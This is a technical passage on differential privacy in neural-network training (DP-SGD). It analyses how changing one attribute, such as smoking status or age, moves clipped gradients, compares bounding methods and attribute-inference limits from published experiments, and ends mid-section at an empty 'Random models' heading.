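Adding a third layer removes this protection. A first-layer unit can now affect the score along several paths, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, and smoking can determine which paths are active. Suppose the first layer outputs h, which has a weight of 0.01 on each of the nine attributes, and r, which is 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers. The second layer computes max(0, 10h − 1.8r) and max(0, 1.8r − 10h), and the output layer adds them. For our patient h = 0.09, so the score is again 0.9 with or without smoking. But raising h increases the score of a non-smoker and decreases that of a smoker, so changing the smoking attribute reverses the gradient for the weights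 that produce h. Over all the weights, the clipped gradient changes by 1.97C.

This example shows that an ordinary architecture can come within 2% of the clipping bound for a yes-or-no attribute coded 0 or 1, which logistic regression with the same inputs can't do. The weights are hand-picked, so the example doesn't show how often training produces anything similar.

The result for labels in logistic regression also holds for any neural network with a single output probability. The gradient is p − y times the gradient of the score, and the label appears only in p − y, so changing the label reverses the direction of the gradient, however many layers the network has.

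### The mixed-derivative bound

There is a general way to bound the effect of an attribute without working out angles. Imagine the attribute sliding gradually from its old value x_j to its new value x_j′, with everything else fixed. The gradient traces a path, and the speed along this path is the length of the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂w∂x_j. This is a vector with one coordinate per weight, which gives the rate at which that coordinate of the gradient changes with the attribute. The path can't be longer than the size of the change times the greatest speed, so

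‖g′ − g‖ ≤ |x_j′ − x_j| · max ‖∂²L/∂w∂x_j‖.

Clipping never increases the distance between two gradients, so the right-hand side also bounds how far the clipped gradient can move. The inequality still holds for a smoking attribute coded 0 or 1, because the network's formula is defined for the values in between even though the attribute never takes them.

In logistic regression, the mixed derivative is

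p(1 − p)w_j x + (p − y)e_j,

where w_j is the weight of smoking. For our patient its greatest length along the path is 0.61. The actual movement was 0.50 before clipping and 0.35 after, so the bound is reasonably close.

Privacy accounting requires a bound that holds for every patient. If the trainer caps the weight of smoking at 0.5 and every patient has ten attributes between 0 and 1, the length of the mixed derivative is at most 0.5 × √10/4 + 1 = 1.40. With C = 1, this improves on the bound of 2C = 2, but for patients like ours the calculation with angles gave 0.49. The mixed derivative gives a looser bound because it adds the maximum sizes of terms that can't all reach their maximums at once.

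### Why the maximum is hard to find

For a neural network, the accountant needs the maximum over every patient and all weights that training might reach. DP-SGD adds normal noise to the weights at every step, and because this noise has no upper limit, training could reach any set of weights. In the two-layer network, the part of the mixed derivative that comes from the changing prediction contains the product of three weights, so it becomes eight times as large if every weight doubles and the prediction stays near 50%.

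Depth makes the problem worse. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If each layer can double a distance, a bound computed layer by layer doubles each time and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after ten layers. The network's true constant may be much smaller, because it reaches this bound only if the difference leaving each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

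*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) measured this gap on small ReLU networks with two inputs, where a fine grid of test points gives nearly the true constant. For four layers, multiplying the layer bounds gave 33, while the grid gave about 6.6. For ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and about 17. A refined method that examines neighbouring layers in pairs lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463, which is still more than 100 times too large. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was about 36 million and the refined bound about 5.5 million.

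These figures describe how the network's output responds to its input. The gradient's response to an attribute depends on the same products of layers, plus other terms. DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the sensitivity bound, so a bound that is 1,000 times too large results in 1,000 times too much noise.

#### The jump in a ReLU unit

With ReLU units, the mixed-derivative bound has no finite value. For example, a network might have one unit, whose only input is age in decades. The weight on age is 1, the intercept is −5 and the output weight is 1, so the unit turns on at age 50. In this example, the patient is healthy and C = 1.

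One day before the patient's 50th birthday, the unit is off and the gradient is zero. One day after it, the unit is on and the predicted probability is very close to 50%. The gradient is then about 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for the weight on age and 0.5 for the intercept, which gives it a length of 2.55. Clipping shortens it to C = 1, so a two-day difference in age moves the clipped gradient by C. A two-minute difference across the same birthday would move it just as far, so the ratio of the change in the clipped gradient to the change in age has no upper limit.

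The slope of the unit's output jumps at age 50, and the gradient contains that slope. The network's prediction doesn't jump, because the output rises gradually from zero. A smooth activation function such as tanh removes the jump in slope, but large weights can make the transition arbitrarily steep.

#### Hardness of exact computation

Even for a fixed network, the exact Lipschitz constant can be very hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network M₂·ReLU(M₁x), with weight matrices M₁ and M₂, is at most a given number ℓ. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every such network.

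The proof turns an NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, into a question about a network. Each unit is either on or off, and each combination corresponds to a corner of the hypercube. A network with 20 units has about a million combinations, and one with 100 has more than 10³⁰.

Approximation can be hard too. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that the constant is hard to approximate even within a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs, whether distance is measured by the sum of the coordinate changes or by the largest one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the NP-hardness of exact computation for two layers to a family of distance measures. For three layers, it cites a result by Froese and co-workers that approximation within any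 factor is NP-hard.

All these theorems concern the worst case over networks and how the output responds to the whole input. They don't prove that one attribute's effect on the gradient is NP-hard to bound, and they don't rule out good bounds for particular networks. The two-layer network's limit of √2·C, for example, didn't require searching through activation patterns. Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) wrote in *DP-SGD Without Clipping* that the sensitivity of the gradient to the input "remains largely unexplored".

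### What clipping alone can guarantee

Cherubin and colleagues give a contrived gradient function that returns (C, 0, 0, …) for one value of an attribute and (−C, 0, 0, …) for the other. Both gradients have length C, so clipping leaves them unchanged, and they are 2C apart. Any proof of a bound below 2C must therefore use some property of the gradients other than their clipped length.

The paper expresses doubt that reasonable assumptions of this kind are available, and instead measures the gradient's movement during training. Its argument doesn't imply that real attributes leak as much as the contrived one.

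In the three-layer example, though, the clipped gradient moves by 1.97C in a single step, so assuming only that the model is a ReLU network does not rule out such reversals. Useful assumptions have to restrict the weights, the inputs or the architecture more tightly.

### Training methods that restrict the network

Several training methods impose such restrictions to calculate a maximum gradient length and so avoid clipping the finished gradient, because clipping can bias training and requires a separate gradient for each record. Their bounds apply to a whole record. If the maximum is K, replacing the record or changing one of its attributes can still move the gradient by up to 2K.

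#### Symbolic sensitivity analysis

Ziller and colleagues built a system to find the maximum gradient length when inputs and weights are restricted to permitted ranges. The system writes out the length as a formula before processing any data. An optimiser then searches for the formula's largest value within those ranges, and this value replaces C in setting the noise.

The paper's worked example is a database query for an invented quantity, age × weight / height². For this query, the method does give the effect of a single attribute. The derivative with respect to age is weight/height², so if nobody weighs more than 150 kg or is shorter than 1.5 m, changing one person's age by ten years changes the answer by at most 667. Without a minimum height, the change would have no finite bound.

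For neural networks, they bound only the length of the whole gradient and leave analyzing single features to future work. The guarantee also requires the global maximum of the formula, which they say may be very hard to estimate precisely for complex functions. Compilation time grows with the square of the number of parameters. They estimate 60 hours on one processor core for a network with 2.5 million parameters, so a network ten times as large would take about eight months. They report no accuracy results, so it is unknown how much the restrictions affect accuracy.

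#### Backpropagation clipping

In an ordinary fully connected layer, the gradient for one record is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the *upstream gradient*, which describes how the loss responds to the layer's output. *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) clips the input to length C₁ and the upstream gradient to length C₂. The record's gradient for that layer then has length at most C₁C₂, whatever the weights. Modifying the second clipping step gives the same bound for convolutional layers, which are common in image models.

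The paper compares this method with the best earlier DP-SGD results on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10.

| Data | Earlier DP-SGD | Backpropagation clipping | Same clipping without noise | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% at ε = 2.93 | 98.7% at ε = 0.07 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% at ε = 2.7 | 88.6% at ε = 0.87 | 88.7% | 89.4% |
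| CIFAR-10 | 66.2% at ε = 7.53 | 74.0% at ε = 3.64 | 74.4% | 76.9% |

The last two columns show that the clipping itself lowers accuracy by between 0.1 points (on MNIST) and 2.5 points (on CIFAR-10). The convolutional layers can't use intercepts or the usual padding at the edges of an image, because the proof doesn't cover either. The method also has two clipping lengths to tune instead of one.

The MNIST result calls for caution because the reported accuracy loss, only 0.2 points, is surprisingly small for the amount of noise required. Under the paper's own privacy formula, reaching ε = 0.07 after 25 passes through the data with four trainable layers requires noise nearly 700 times a layer's sensitivity in every coordinate. Each batch has only 4,096 records, and the layers have thousands of coordinates.

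Even if the bound is sound, it is of little use for a single attribute. The angle between two versions of a layer's gradient depends on the angle between the two inputs and the angle between the two upstream gradients. Backpropagation clipping limits the lengths of these vectors but not the angles between them. If changing the smoking attribute reverses the upstream gradient, as in the three-layer example, the layer's gradient can still move by almost 2C₁C₂.

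#### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Béthune and colleagues restrict the weights themselves. After every noisy step, the trainer adjusts each weight matrix so that it can't stretch any vector. The method also needs a known maximum input length and a loss whose slope has a known maximum. It works forwards through the network to bound the length of each layer's input, and backwards to bound the length of the upstream gradient. Multiplying the two bounds gives the maximum gradient length for each layer.

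The restriction keeps the bound from growing exponentially with depth. If each of D layers can stretch distances by a factor K greater than 1, the bound on the gradient grows like K^D. If K is 1 and the layers have no intercepts, it grows only like √D. If K is less than 1, the signal fades with depth and the network can hardly learn. The paper therefore favours layers that preserve the lengths of gradients as closely as possible.

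On nine tabular datasets at ε = 1, the new method scored lower than DP-SGD on six, usually by a small margin, tied on one, and scored higher on two. Scores are the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The largest loss was on a marketing-campaign dataset, where the new method scored 82.2 and DP-SGD scored 90.0. The largest gain was on a yeast dataset with only 1,187 records, where the new method scored 75.1 and DP-SGD scored 66.8. The new method often trained faster, taking 80 seconds instead of 820 on census data.

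Its best reported CIFAR-10 accuracy in a comparison at ε = 20, without pre-training or data augmentation, was 47.4%, far below the 74.0% that Stevens and colleagues report at ε = 3.64. The two papers used different architectures, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

Béthune and colleagues also compared real gradients with the calculated upper bound. In their best CIFAR-10 network, gradients in the last layer reached about 30% to 50% of the bound, but those in deeper layers stayed below 10%. One reason is that the calculation assumes every input has the maximum length and points in the worst-case direction. The bound is therefore too large even when a whole record changes, rather than a single attribute.

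#### Weight clipping

*DP-SGD with weight clipping* (Barczewski and Ramon, 2023) allows more variation. Its method, Lip-DP-SGD, shrinks a layer's weights only when their norm exceeds a threshold. At each step it calculates the bound from the current weights, so smaller weights lead to less noise. Using the current weights causes no additional privacy loss, because they come from earlier noisy steps. The maximum length of a layer's gradient is the product of the largest input to that layer, the maximum slope of the loss, and the stretching factors of all later layers.

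The method was more accurate than DP-SGD on all seven tabular datasets tested, each at a fixed ε between 0.4 and 3.9. On Adult, which uses census records to predict income, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.1% at ε = 0.414. The largest gain was on student dropout data, from 76.3% to 81.9% at ε = 1.326. The paper also reports better results than earlier methods on the same three image collections. A variant that always kept the weight norm at the threshold did worse than DP-SGD on the tabular data overall, which suggests that letting the norm vary helps.

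The paper defines the divisor as the largest layer input in the batch. If a patient's record has that largest input, changing the input changes the divisor for every other patient in the batch. The privacy argument needs to account for this effect, which a limit on each patient's own scaled gradient doesn't cover. A fixed maximum input length, as used by Béthune and colleagues, avoids the problem but usually requires more noise.

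#### Noise in the loss function

A more recent method, *Stabilization of Perturbed Loss Function*, adds noise to the loss instead of the gradient. It trains autoencoders, networks that learn to compress a record and reconstruct it. The method replaces each feature's loss with a quadratic approximation. For a feature with value x, the two coefficients that depend on x are 0.5 − x and 0.5x − 0.25. Changing x by t therefore changes these coefficients by |t| and |t|/2, whatever the network's weights are.

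In this rare case, one attribute's effect on a neural network's loss has a simple formula. But the formula's coefficients multiply a quantity that the network computes from the same record, and the analysis treats this quantity as fixed, so the formula covers only part of the attribute's influence. The paper's privacy guarantee concerns one user's whole record. In simulations with data from Fitbit activity trackers, the paper's method achieved up to 3.5% higher reconstruction accuracy than a version of DP-SGD and took up to 57.2% less time to train.

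### A bound for one attribute

The restrictions in these methods can be combined to bound one attribute's effect as well. Consider a two-layer network without intercepts that uses tanh instead of ReLU, and cap both layers so that neither can stretch a vector. Let X be the maximum length of the input. When an attribute changes by 1, the gradient for the first layer moves by at most

X/4 + 0.77X + 1.

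The three terms correspond to the three places where the attribute enters the gradient. The prediction error contributes X/4, because p changes by at most 1/4 for each unit of change in the score. The activation pattern contributes 0.77X, because the slope of tanh changes at a rate of at most 0.77; with ReLU, this term would be infinite. The attribute's own entry in the input contributes 1.

The gradient for the second layer changes by at most X/4 + 1. If the hospital records ten attributes, each between 0 and 1, then X = √10. The bounds for the two layers are 4.23 and 1.79, so the whole gradient changes by at most √(4.23² + 1.79²) = 4.59.

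With C = 1, this bound is useless for smoking because it is more than twice the 2C bound that clipping already guarantees. But the bound shrinks in proportion to the change in the input. If the model divides age by 100, changing a patient's age by ten years changes the input by 0.1, so the gradient changes by at most 0.46. After one full-batch step with σ = 1, an attacker choosing between the two ages would be right at most 59% of the time, compared with 84% under the clipping bound.

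This bound holds for every patient and for all weights within the caps, so a privacy accountant could use it. The hospital would have to enforce the caps throughout training and accept any loss of accuracy. If the attacker is choosing between two ages 50 years apart, the bound exceeds 2C again. For smoking and other yes-or-no attributes, any useful bound for this network would require a tighter calculation or stricter caps.

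## The Adult and Purchase experiments: measuring an attribute's effect during training

A computer can measure how far a change in one attribute moves a neural network's clipped gradient at any training step by trying every value of the attribute, even without a general formula for the effect. Cherubin and colleagues built this measurement into DP-SGD and applied it to people's ages in census data and to a single purchase in shopping data. They used the measured distances, rather than attacks on the models, to calculate an upper limit on how often any attacker could correctly guess the attribute, and compared it with the limit for a whole record.

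### Bayes security

The formula gives a score called *Bayes security*, which is one minus the largest advantage any attacker can have, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. Advantage is the gain in success rate divided by the largest possible gain. A score of 1 means training reveals nothing about the secret. If the secret has two equally likely values, a score of β limits the attacker's success rate to 1 − β/2, so a score of 0.98 allows at most 51% correct guesses.

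To calculate the score for a training run, Cherubin and colleagues assume the strongest attacker, who sees every update and can isolate the target's contribution plus noise. But the attacker doesn't know which batches included the target. Over T steps there are 2^T possible patterns of inclusion, so the attacker sees a draw from a mixture of 2^T bell curves.

No exact formula is known for the total variation between two such mixtures. The paper therefore replaces each mixture with a single bell curve centred on the average contribution, which at each step is the sampling rate q times the gradient. For two bell curves of equal width there is an exact formula, and it gives

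β ≥ 1 − erf(qΔ / (2√2·σC)) − error term.

Here erf(x) is the error function, equal to 2Φ(√2·x) − 1. Δ is the square root of the sum, over all steps, of the squared distance between the two versions of the clipped gradient.

Without the error term, the attacker's success rate is at most Φ(qΔ/2σC). This is the formula from the logistic regression example with an extra factor of q. Suppose that changing a patient's smoking status moves the clipped gradient by 0.35C at each of 10,000 steps, so Δ = 35C. With q = 0.01 and σ = 1, the success rate is at most Φ(0.175), or about 57%. If the gradient moved by 2C at every step, the bound would be 84%.

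In the paper's version of membership inference, an attacker must decide which of two candidate records was in the training data. The limit is therefore the one for substitute adjacency, where the movement is up to 2C at every step and Δ = 2C√T. This limit can be calculated from q, T and σ alone, and the formula is orders of magnitude faster to evaluate than a numerical accountant. Calculating the limit for an attribute also requires the actual distances.

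### The measurement at each step

The modified training loop works as follows.

1. The trainer draws a random batch as usual.
2. For every record in the batch, the trainer fills in each possible value of the secret attribute, leaves the other attributes alone, and computes the clipped gradient each time.
3. The trainer finds the largest distance between any two of these gradients for the same record, and keeps the largest such distance in the batch. This is R_t.
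4. The trainer completes the DP-SGD step with the real records.

After the last step, √(R₁² + … + R_T²) replaces Δ in the formula. Each R_t applies to the most exposed record in its batch and the two attribute values that are easiest to tell apart for that record. The attribute changes the gradient less for most people in the batch.

The amount of computation depends on how many values the attribute can take. A purchase attribute has two values, so each record needs two gradients and one distance. Ages from 17 to 90 give 74 values, so a batch of 256 people needs 18,944 gradients and about 690,000 distances. The number of distances grows with the square of the number of values.

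A version that needs less computation averages a record's gradients over all values of the attribute, finds the gradient furthest from this average, and doubles its distance from the average. By the triangle inequality, no two of the record's gradients can be further apart than this. The result may be up to twice the largest distance between any two of them. On the census data, this version reduced computation by about a factor of ten.

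The trainer can also save time by testing only the values that seem likely to be furthest apart. For a pixel, Cherubin and colleagues suggest testing only black and white. This relies on a guess about the network, since a middle value could in principle produce the most distant gradient.

### What the experiments found

The Adult dataset has 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The secret attribute is age. The Purchase dataset has 197,324 customers and 600 yes-or-no attributes, each recording whether the customer bought a particular item. The secret attribute is the first of the 600.

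Cherubin and colleagues trained a fully connected network on each dataset for 30 passes through the data, with average batch sizes of 256 for Adult and 512 for Purchase. They chose the noise multipliers, 3.51 for Adult and 1.8 for Purchase, to give a membership score of 0.9 after 20 passes. The best models reached 83% accuracy on Adult and 73% on Purchase, with these limits on an attacker:

| Data | What the attacker infers | Bayes security | Success rate, two equally likely answers | True positive rate at 10% false positives |
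|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Age | 0.93 | 53% | 16% |
| Adult | Membership | 0.88 | 56% | 20% |
| Purchase | One purchase | 0.99 | 51% | 11% |
| Purchase | Membership | 0.87 | 57% | 23% |

The last column concerns an attacker who wants to identify one particular value, such as "bought the item", and accepts a false alarm for 10% of the people without it. The paper's formula for this column, 1 + 0.10 − β, gives 22% for membership on Adult. The printed value is 20%, which matches the score of 0.9 after 20 passes.

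At that point the accounted ε for Adult was about 0.5, which most people would consider very safe. An attacker who knows every other record and sees every update could still pick the right one of two candidate records up to 55% of the time.

### How far the gradients moved

The paper doesn't print the distances R_t, but the published scores are enough to estimate them. The attribute and membership scores for each dataset share the same q, σ and number of steps, so these cancel when one divides the inverse error functions:

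typical R_t / 2C = erf⁻¹(1 − β for the attribute) / erf⁻¹(1 − β for membership).

"Typical" here means the root mean square over all steps. The ratio is 0.58 for age and 0.08 for the purchase. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, the true ratio could be from 0.52 to 0.65 for age and from 0.04 to 0.12 for the purchase. This calculation assumes the published scores are correct apart from rounding, and it ignores the error term.

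For the most exposed person in a batch, changing age moves the clipped gradient by roughly C to 1.3C, and changing a purchase moves it by roughly 0.07C to 0.24C. The clipping bound is less than twice the measured movement for age but at least eight times that for a purchase.

The paper doesn't investigate why the two attributes differ so much. One likely reason is that R_t for age covers the two most distant of 74 values, possibly a teenager and a 90-year-old, while a purchase has only two values and is one of 600 inputs. In logistic regression, adding one purchase to a customer's 100 others turns the gradient by less than 6 degrees, and moves it by about 0.1C if the gradients before and after the change are both long enough to be clipped. The Purchase model is a neural network, so this limit doesn't apply to it, but the estimate from the published scores is similar.

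Cherubin and colleagues argue that someone worried only about attribute inference can train with less noise and get a more accurate model. For Purchase, according to the formula, σ could fall from 1.8 to about 0.14 before the attribute became as exposed as membership is at 1.8. But they advise against using the formula when σ is below 1, because the single bell curve then approximates the mixture poorly. Training with less noise would also take the weights along a different path, where the distances R_t could be larger.

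### One run and one batch at a time

The attribute scores hold only for the run on which they were measured. R_t depends on the current weights, which depend on the noise added at earlier steps, so a second run would give different distances. The bound 2C, by contrast, holds for every path that training could take. An attacker's success rate is an average over all these paths, so the distances from one path can't strictly bound it. Privacy accounting for individual records also relies on gradients measured in one run, so it has the same limitation.

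A second problem is that the proof counts the benefit of sampling twice. The factor q in the formula reflects the attacker's uncertainty about which batches contained the target. Using it requires the target's distance at every step, whether or not the target was in the batch, but the algorithm measures only the records in the batch. The proof justifies this on the grounds that an absent record can't influence the weights at that step. That is true, but q already accounts for the record's absence.

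This does little harm when records are similar, because the most exposed person in one batch resembles the most exposed person in the next, but it can do more harm when one record is unusual. Suppose one customer's purchase moves the gradient by 2C whenever that customer is in the batch, and nobody else's moves it at all. The customer is in only 0.26% of the batches, so the typical R_t is √0.0026, or 5%, of 2C. The calculated score would be 0.994, but the right score for this customer is the Purchase membership score of 0.87. The published Purchase score of 0.99 doesn't rule out such a customer.

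Measuring every training record at every step would fix this problem. When discussing running time, Cherubin and colleagues mention computing gradients for the whole training set at each step. If their program did this, the problem doesn't affect their results, but the published algorithm and proof use only the batch.

### The size of the error term

The theorem gives the error only as O(√(qT)/σ), without a constant, but the proof in the appendix has enough detail to calculate a bound. Replacing both mixtures with single bell curves introduces a total error of at most √(q(1 − q)T)/σ, where qT is the number of passes through the data. After 30 passes, this bound is about 1.6 for Adult and 3.0 for Purchase. Bayes security lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting either number leaves no guarantee.

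The true error is far smaller, because the proof's estimate assumes that the attacker knows which batches contained the target, and most of the protection from sampling comes from the attacker not knowing this. Cherubin and colleagues also compared their membership formula with a precise numerical accountant. At q = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the two scores differed by at most 0.01 for runs of up to 50 passes, and by about 0.02 at 100 passes. They did not make this comparison for attributes.

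A more recent result can be used to estimate the missing error. In *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) study training in which each record enters one randomly chosen batch per pass. They prove that as the number of batches per pass grows and the number of passes grows in proportion, distinguishing a run with the target from one without it becomes equivalent to distinguishing two bell curves a known distance apart. Applying the same kind of calculation to two values of an attribute, with the distances estimated above, gives an advantage of at most about 0.072 for age and 0.013 for the purchase, compared with the 0.07 and 0.01 implied by the published scores. The approximation therefore seems adequate at these settings, although the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

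#### A reversed pair of numbers

The paper also compares the full measurement on Adult with an approximation that takes less computation. Doubling the distance from the average can only overestimate R_t, so for the same run the approximation must give an equal or lower security score, as Cherubin and colleagues say. Yet after 20 passes they report about 0.945 for the full measurement and 0.950 for the approximation. An earlier version of the paper has the same figures.

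The paper doesn't explain the order of the two scores. They may have been swapped, or each version may have measured a separate training run, in which case different noise would have produced different distances. The gap of 0.005 is too small to change the main result, since 0.945 implies a typical R_t of 55% of 2C for age, and 0.950 implies 50%. But if the scores come from separate runs, their difference doesn't measure the precision lost by using the version that needs less computation.

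#### The finished model

All these scores are for an attacker who sees every intermediate update. Cherubin and colleagues report that they tried and failed to prove a better limit for an attacker who sees only the finished model. They tried to track which later gradients the target could have affected through the weights. But the chance that a record has already been used is 63% after one pass and 99% after five, so nearly every later gradient counts as affected and the limit hardly improves.

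### Publishing the score

A score calculated from private data could leak that data, and Cherubin and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reveal membership. If one of two candidate records always has the largest distance in the batch, and the two have different distances, an attacker can work out from the score which one was in the training data. They recommend keeping the score secret if membership is sensitive.

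They claim that the score reveals nothing about the attribute, because R_t is a maximum over all the attribute's possible values. For example, the maximum is the same whether or not a patient smokes, since the trainer tries both answers.

The argument is correct for the first step, when the weights don't yet depend on anyone's data. If a smoker is in the first batch, his real record affects the weights, and R₂ depends on those weights. So from the second step on, R_t can differ slightly according to whether he smokes.

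An attacker who has seen all the updates already knows these weights, so the score tells him nothing new about them. But the score also depends on which records were in each batch, and the privacy analysis assumes that nobody outside knows this. An attacker who has only the finished model would also learn something about the intermediate weights from the score. A single score, rounded to two decimals and published after training, can reveal very little about the batches or the weights. The full list of R_t values could reveal much more. If one patient's distance stands out, the list shows which batches included him, and the attacker can ignore the noise from all the other steps.

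### Bounds from the privacy curve

More recent work on attribute inference mostly starts from the privacy guarantee instead of measuring gradients. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues use the whole *privacy curve* f. For each false positive rate α, f(α) is the lowest false negative rate that any attacker could achieve when testing whether a record was in the data. A single pair of ε and δ only roughly describes this curve.

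Let b be the attacker's *baseline*, the highest success rate possible without seeing the model. The paper proves that the success rate with the model is at most

1 − f(b).

If the trainer leaves the patient out, the model contains no information from his record, so the attacker guesses his attribute correctly with probability at most b. A correct guess depends on the model's output, and the privacy curve limits how much including the patient can raise the probability of any such event. With him included, the probability of a correct guess is therefore at most 1 − f(b). Because the curve is convex, the bound still holds after averaging over all possible values of his attribute.

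The proof compares a run with the record to a run without it, so a curve calculated under add/remove adjacency is enough. For one full-batch step, 1 − f(b) equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + 1/σ). With σ = 1, the limit is 84% for a baseline of 50% and 9% for a baseline of 1%. The 84% limit is the same as the one obtained for logistic regression from the clipping bound of 2C.

Kulynych and colleagues avoid the error term by calculating the curve with standard accounting software. They describe the earlier analysis by Cherubin and colleagues as approximate. For the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6, they show that no attack can raise the success rate by more than 52 percentage points, whatever the baseline. A standard calculation from ε gives a limit of more than 99 points, and a more elaborate older method gives 73.

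An attacker's possible gain should be interpreted relative to the baseline. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the paper reports a possible gain of less than 0.001 percentage points. But an attacker who answers "healthy" for everyone is already right 99.99% of the time, and even identifying every sick person would add only 0.01 points. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that sick people are safe. The paper warns that an organisation could make a release look safer by choosing an unrealistically low baseline. It also gives a tighter bound for yes-or-no attributes whose two values aren't equally likely.

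*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) also derives limits on particular attacks from a privacy guarantee. It notes that these limits overlap mathematically with auditing results, although an audit has a different purpose.

For membership, Ertan and van Dijk give a formula with no error term. With M batches per pass and E passes, the attacker's success rate at detecting an added record is at most

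1/2 + (1/4)·√((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

Replacing one record with another amounts to removing a record and then adding one, so doubling the part above 1/2 covers a replacement. At the noise levels and batch sizes of the two experiments, the limit after 30 passes is 57% for Adult and 58% for Purchase, provided the trainer uses each record exactly once per pass, in a randomly chosen batch. These limits also apply to a change in any attribute, since that is one way of replacing a record, but they can't show that a purchase is harder to infer than an age.

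Measured distances and privacy curves are useful for different attributes. The table compares them for the two experiments. Its last column uses the bell-curve limit of Ertan and van Dijk as an approximate privacy curve. The middle row assumes that all 74 ages are equally likely.

| What the attacker guesses | Success rate without the model | Limit from measured distances | Limit from the privacy curve |
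|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two ages | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| Exact age | 1.4% | 8% | 1.9% |
| Whether the customer bought the item | 50% | 51% | 57% |

For the purchase, measurement gives the lower of the two limits because the attribute barely moves the gradient, which the privacy curve does not account for. For exact age, the privacy curve gives the lower limit, even though it assumes the largest movement that clipping allows. Bayes security allows the attacker to close 7% of the gap between the baseline and certainty, and a baseline of 1.4% leaves a gap of 98.6 percentage points. The privacy curve allows a much smaller gain when the baseline is low. Neither paper combines the two methods, so no published limit uses both the measured movement of the gradient and the attacker's low baseline.

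## Image classifiers: privacy accounts for individual records

Standard accounting assumes that every record contributes a clipped gradient of length C at every step, but many real gradients are shorter. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports how often clipping takes effect when language models train privately with C = 0.1. Clipping shortened every gradient at every step when GPT-2 learned to generate text. In three sentence-classification tasks, it shortened only 20% to 60% of gradients on average, so the accounting overstated the influence of the rest.

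The length of a gradient is easier to use than the distance the gradient moves when an attribute changes, because the accounting formulas already contain a length, the clipping threshold C. Replacing C with the true length of each record's gradient gives each record its own ε.

### A separate ε for each record

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compute privacy accounts for individual records used to train image classifiers. The attacker can subtract every gradient except the target's. If the target isn't in the training data, this leaves noise centred on zero. If it is, the noise is centred on the target's clipped gradient with probability q and on zero otherwise. How well anyone can tell these cases apart depends only on q, the noise's standard deviation σC and the length ℓ of the clipped gradient.

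The method measures this with the *Rényi divergence* of order α,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where P/Q is the ratio of the two probability densities and E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. A higher α gives more weight to the most revealing outputs. These losses add up over the steps, and adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) to the total gives a valid ε. The accountant tries many values of α and keeps the lowest result.

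For α = 2 the loss in one step is

ln(1 + q²(e^(ℓ²/(σC)²) − 1)).

With q = 0.01 and σ = 1, a record whose gradient has length C has a privacy loss of 0.00017 in one step. A record whose gradient has length 0.1C has a loss of 0.000001, about 170 times less. Their ε values differ by a smaller factor, roughly the square root of 170 when ε is small.

An exact account requires every record's gradient at every step, but ordinary training computes only those in the batch. Yu and colleagues therefore measure the lengths of all records' gradients a few times per pass through the data and reuse them in between. They also round each length to the nearest hundredth of C. Rounding reduces the number of divergences to compute from about 10 million to 100, and the time from seven hours to less than three seconds. The estimates for 1,000 randomly chosen records had a correlation above 0.99 with the exact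 values. A variant clips each gradient to its last measured length, so that the recorded length is an upper limit on the length of the clipped gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.0% with this variant and 74.1% without it.

### The spread on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Yu and colleagues trained a 16-layer convolutional network on it for 300 passes, with C = 1, an average batch size of 4,096 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For comparison, they trained a smaller network on MNIST's handwritten digits.

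| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ε | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| Share of records at the worst case | about 35% | about 3% |
| ε at the 10th percentile | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| Median ε | 6.7 | 0.43 |
| Average ε | 5.9 | 0.69 |

The lowest ε on CIFAR-10 was 1.0, but the median image's ε was only 14% below the worst case. On MNIST, the median ε was less than a fifth of the worst case. The network learns digits quickly, and once it classifies a record correctly with high confidence, that record's gradient becomes short.

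The records that the model predicts badly have the weakest privacy protection. Cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, had an average ε 44.2% higher than automobiles, the class with the highest accuracy. When the network predicted gender from photographs of faces, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35.1% higher than the group with the highest accuracy. In every dataset tested, the correlation between a record's ε and the logarithm of its final training loss was above 0.9.

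These figures also depend on the choice of C. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues set C to multiples of the median gradient length at the start of training. About 2% of the images reached the worst-case ε when C was 1.5 times the median, and nearly 70% did when it was a tenth of the median. Lowering C from 1.5 to 0.5 times the median raised the average ε for cats from 4.8 to 7.4, and for ships from 4.2 to 5.5. A low clipping norm makes most gradients equally long, so individual accounting can lower ε only slightly below the worst case for most images.

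### Random models

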